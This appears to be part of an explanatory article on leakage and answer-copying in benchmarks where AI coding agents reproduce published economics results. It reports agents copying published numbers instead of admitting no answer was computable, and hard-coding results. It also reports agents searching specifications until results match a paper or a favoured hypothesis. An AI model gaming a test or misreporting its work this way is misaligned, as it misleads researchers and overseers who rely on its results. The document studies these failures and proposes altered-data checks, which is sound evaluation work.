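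### Papers from before and after the cutoff

A model can't have learned a result that became public only after its training data ended, a date known as its knowledge cutoff. If memory inflates scores, agents should do worse on newer papers. Alizadeh and colleagues found no such drop:

| | Cutoff they used | Older papers | Newer papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | April 2025 | 93.3% | 96.2% |
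| Codex | May 2024 | 62.9% | 62.5% |

Both of Codex's figures are above its overall score of 62.1 percent, so the breakdown must leave out some tasks or weight them differently.

The cutoff dates are a bigger problem. Kohler and colleagues tested the same two models and give August 2025 as the cutoff for both. Of the 54 papers, 23 appeared after May 2024 but only six after August 2025. If the later date is right, 17 of Codex's 23 "newer" papers could have been in its training data, and the comparison is weak evidence about memory.

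This problem affects Claude Code's comparison less, because six of its eight newer papers also came out after August 2025. But those eight papers supply only about 33 tasks. Assuming the tasks are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 5-point advantage for older papers to a 10-point advantage for newer ones. A large effect of memory is therefore unlikely, but an effect of a few points remains possible.

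Kohler and colleagues ran a smaller check of their own, testing Claude Code and Codex on ten papers from the *Economic Journal*, five published before August 2025 and five after. Neither agent's grades differed significantly between the two groups, though grades were slightly higher for the newer papers.

With five papers in each group, and assuming that grades vary between papers with a standard deviation of one letter grade, the two averages would have to differ by about one and a half grades to be statistically significant. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a grade would require about 64 papers in each group.

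Publication dates are also an imperfect guide to what a model has seen, because economists often circulate working papers for years before publication. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated their comparison using preprint dates and found a similar pattern. Kohler and colleagues say that their check can't rule out leakage in later stages of training, when developers may train a model on tasks that resemble the test.

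The two checks make it unlikely that agents mainly recite memorized answers. If they did, their scores should have fallen sharply on the newer papers.

### When the answer is within reach

In early versions of Kohler and colleagues' system, agents could see the published results and often copied them. In the final version, the paper and the original code are still on the same computer but outside the agent's workspace, and the rules forbid the agent from opening them.

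An agent might break the rules, so the researchers audited the runs in two ways. In one audit, a program and a language model each searched the agents' logs for forbidden access. People then inspected the serious cases and repeated any run with a confirmed breach.

The other audit looked for hard-coded numbers, which the agent's script prints without calculating them from the data. A language model judged 293 runs clean and flagged 42. The flagged runs had a lower average grade (2.55 out of 5, against 3.03), so the hard-coded numbers were probably more often guesses or placeholders than copied answers. Neither audit can detect an agent that remembers the published number and keeps adjusting a real regression until it produces that number.

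Alizadeh and colleagues measured what happens when agents do have the paper. They ran the full test with only the anonymized package, again with the paper added, and once more with the paper and a prompt that asked for results close to the published ones:

| | Package only | With the paper | With the paper and the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all 221 tasks | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Codex, all 221 tasks | 62.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
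| Claude Code, 10 tasks without data | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex, 10 tasks without data | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Codex, tasks left unanswered | 17.8% | 12.2% | 0.5% |

Giving the agents the paper raised both overall scores slightly. But on the ten tasks that nobody could reproduce from the package, where the correct answer was "No Data", Claude Code's score fell from 100 to 63.3 percent. It answered incorrectly in 11 of 30 attempts (three per task). The researchers conclude that the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it. In the study of survey cheating, for example, an agent with the paper can read the American result that the package can't produce.

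Copying can be detected only on these ten tasks, because on the other 211 a copied number is the correct answer. Claude Code's score on those 211 rose from about 93 to 96 percent when it had the paper, and there is no way to tell from the scores whether it understood the code better or copied more. Copying could explain most of the gain. If Claude Code had copied the right number for 37 percent of the tasks it missed without the paper, the same rate at which it went wrong on the impossible tasks, its score would have risen by 2.5 points.

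An agent with web access can find answers that the builder never gave it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of severity. In the mildest, the search results contain links that reveal the benchmark's name. In the second, the agent finds context that narrows down the answer. In the most severe, it finds a page with both the question and the answer. When a task is based on a published paper, the paper comes close to being such a page, so keeping the benchmark off the web would not be enough.

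### Working toward a known number

The prompt in the last column of the table presents the task as an effort to report uncertainty honestly, then instructs the agent to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the paper's. It contains no request to cheat, and a researcher could plausibly write something similar in good faith.

Alizadeh and colleagues report that the prompt led both agents to make up answers on the impossible tasks. However, they compare Claude Code's 70 percent score with the prompt against its run without the paper, and Codex's 60 percent against its run with the paper. Both scores should be compared against the run with the paper, because then only the prompt differs. On that comparison, Claude Code did no worse with the prompt, going from 19 to 21 correct answers out of 30, while Codex fell from 27 to 18. There were only ten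 tasks, so even Codex's drop may come from getting three of them wrong every time.

Codex's overall score rose by nearly nine points with the prompt, mainly because it left almost no tasks unanswered. Some of that is probably useful persistence with broken code. But on a test whose answers are published numbers, an agent also gets full marks if it keeps trying specifications until one fits.

In a companion study, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked newer versions of both agents to reproduce 72 published coefficients on immigration and support for social policy without the original code. Codex matched 1.1 percent of them exactly when it had only the methods, and 39.4 percent when it could also see the published table. Claude Code stayed below 1 percent in both conditions.

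With the table, two of Codex's five runs reproduced at least 95.8 percent of the numbers and the other three were near zero, so its average does not represent a typical run. The researchers suggest that in the successful runs Codex worked out the original Stata routine and rounding. A person with the table might do the same, and it is a reasonable way to find out how the original analysis was done. But once the agent has used the published numbers to choose its method, matching them is no longer an independent check.

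The published table also contains an error that can reveal copying. One coefficient has two significance stars although its test statistic justifies only one, so an agent that copied the table would print the extra star. Every reproduction differed from the paper on that star, even when the agent had the paper and the code. In those runs, at least, the agents seem to have calculated their results.

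An agent can also aim for a conclusion without changing its estimates much. In the same study, the two agents tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs. When the prompt asked it to select the results that best fit the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18 of 20, though the average share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7 to 26.0 percent. Codex reached that conclusion in 3 of 20 runs with the neutral prompt and 5 of 20 with the other.

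Claude Code rarely lowered its standards openly. More often, its plan had no rule for what would count as support. At least 10 of the 12 plans without such a rule led to a supportive verdict. A benchmark that scored only the coefficients would have missed nearly all of this behavior.

The wording of the request also matters. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents analyzed four published datasets that showed little or no effect. The agents refused direct requests for significant results, treating them as misconduct. But when the prompt presented the same request as a way of reporting uncertainty, they tried many specifications and produced inflated estimates, especially where the research design left more room for choice.

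In their own experiment, Balani and Panda kept the statistics the same and varied only the instructions. When they asked a model to be "brutally critical" of results that showed a real effect, it wrongly cast doubt on the effect in 29 of 30 reports, compared with none of 30 under neutral instructions. A language model judged the reports, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is very large.

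### New papers, private answers and altered data

The simplest remedy is to use papers published after the model's cutoff. The model then can't recall the results, unless an earlier working paper contained them, but an agent with web access could still copy them. Keeping the set of papers current also takes a lot of work, because each new model has a later cutoff. Only about one in six of Alizadeh and colleagues' candidate papers was usable. At that rate, a builder would need nearly 400 recent candidates to get the 64 new papers needed for a reasonably sensitive comparison. Replacing the papers also makes it hard to compare a new model's score with an old one's.

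Keeping the answers private works well for coursework that a teacher has never posted, or for a study that hasn't come out yet. It helps much less with published papers, whose answers are in the journal. A builder could instead ask for an estimate that the authors never reported, such as the same regression without the last year of data, and run the authors' code to get the answer. But if any answer key is private, outsiders can't find mistakes in it the way one did with CORE-Bench.

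The third option is to alter the data so that the right answer changes. For a linear regression, this takes very little work. If the builder adds *c* points to the score of every tutored pupil, the fitted equation becomes

*score + c × tutored = a + (b + c) × tutored + error*

The coefficient rises by exactly *c*, but the errors don't change, so the standard error doesn't either. With *c* = 3, the correct answer in the tutoring example moves from 6 to 9, and the standard error stays at 1.53. An agent that reports 9 has probably analyzed the file, while one that reports 6 has probably recalled the published number, copied it or worked toward it. A mistake could also produce a 6 by chance.

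Altered data also have drawbacks. The changes must be larger than the tolerance but small enough to look plausible, or a careful agent may treat them as errors and remove them. They must also keep related columns consistent, such as individual scores and school averages. For methods without such a simple formula, the builder has to rerun the authors' code. Anyone who publishes the altered files should label them so that nobody mistakes them for the real data. An agent that remembers the authors' method would still have an advantage, because that method gives the right answer on both versions of the data.

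Even so, altering the data is probably the best way to measure leakage of the published numbers. A builder can give an agent the original and altered versions of the same task in separate runs and compare its scores. This compares each paper with itself, rather than old papers with new ones that may differ in difficulty, so a few dozen papers could reveal an effect that would otherwise take well over a hundred.
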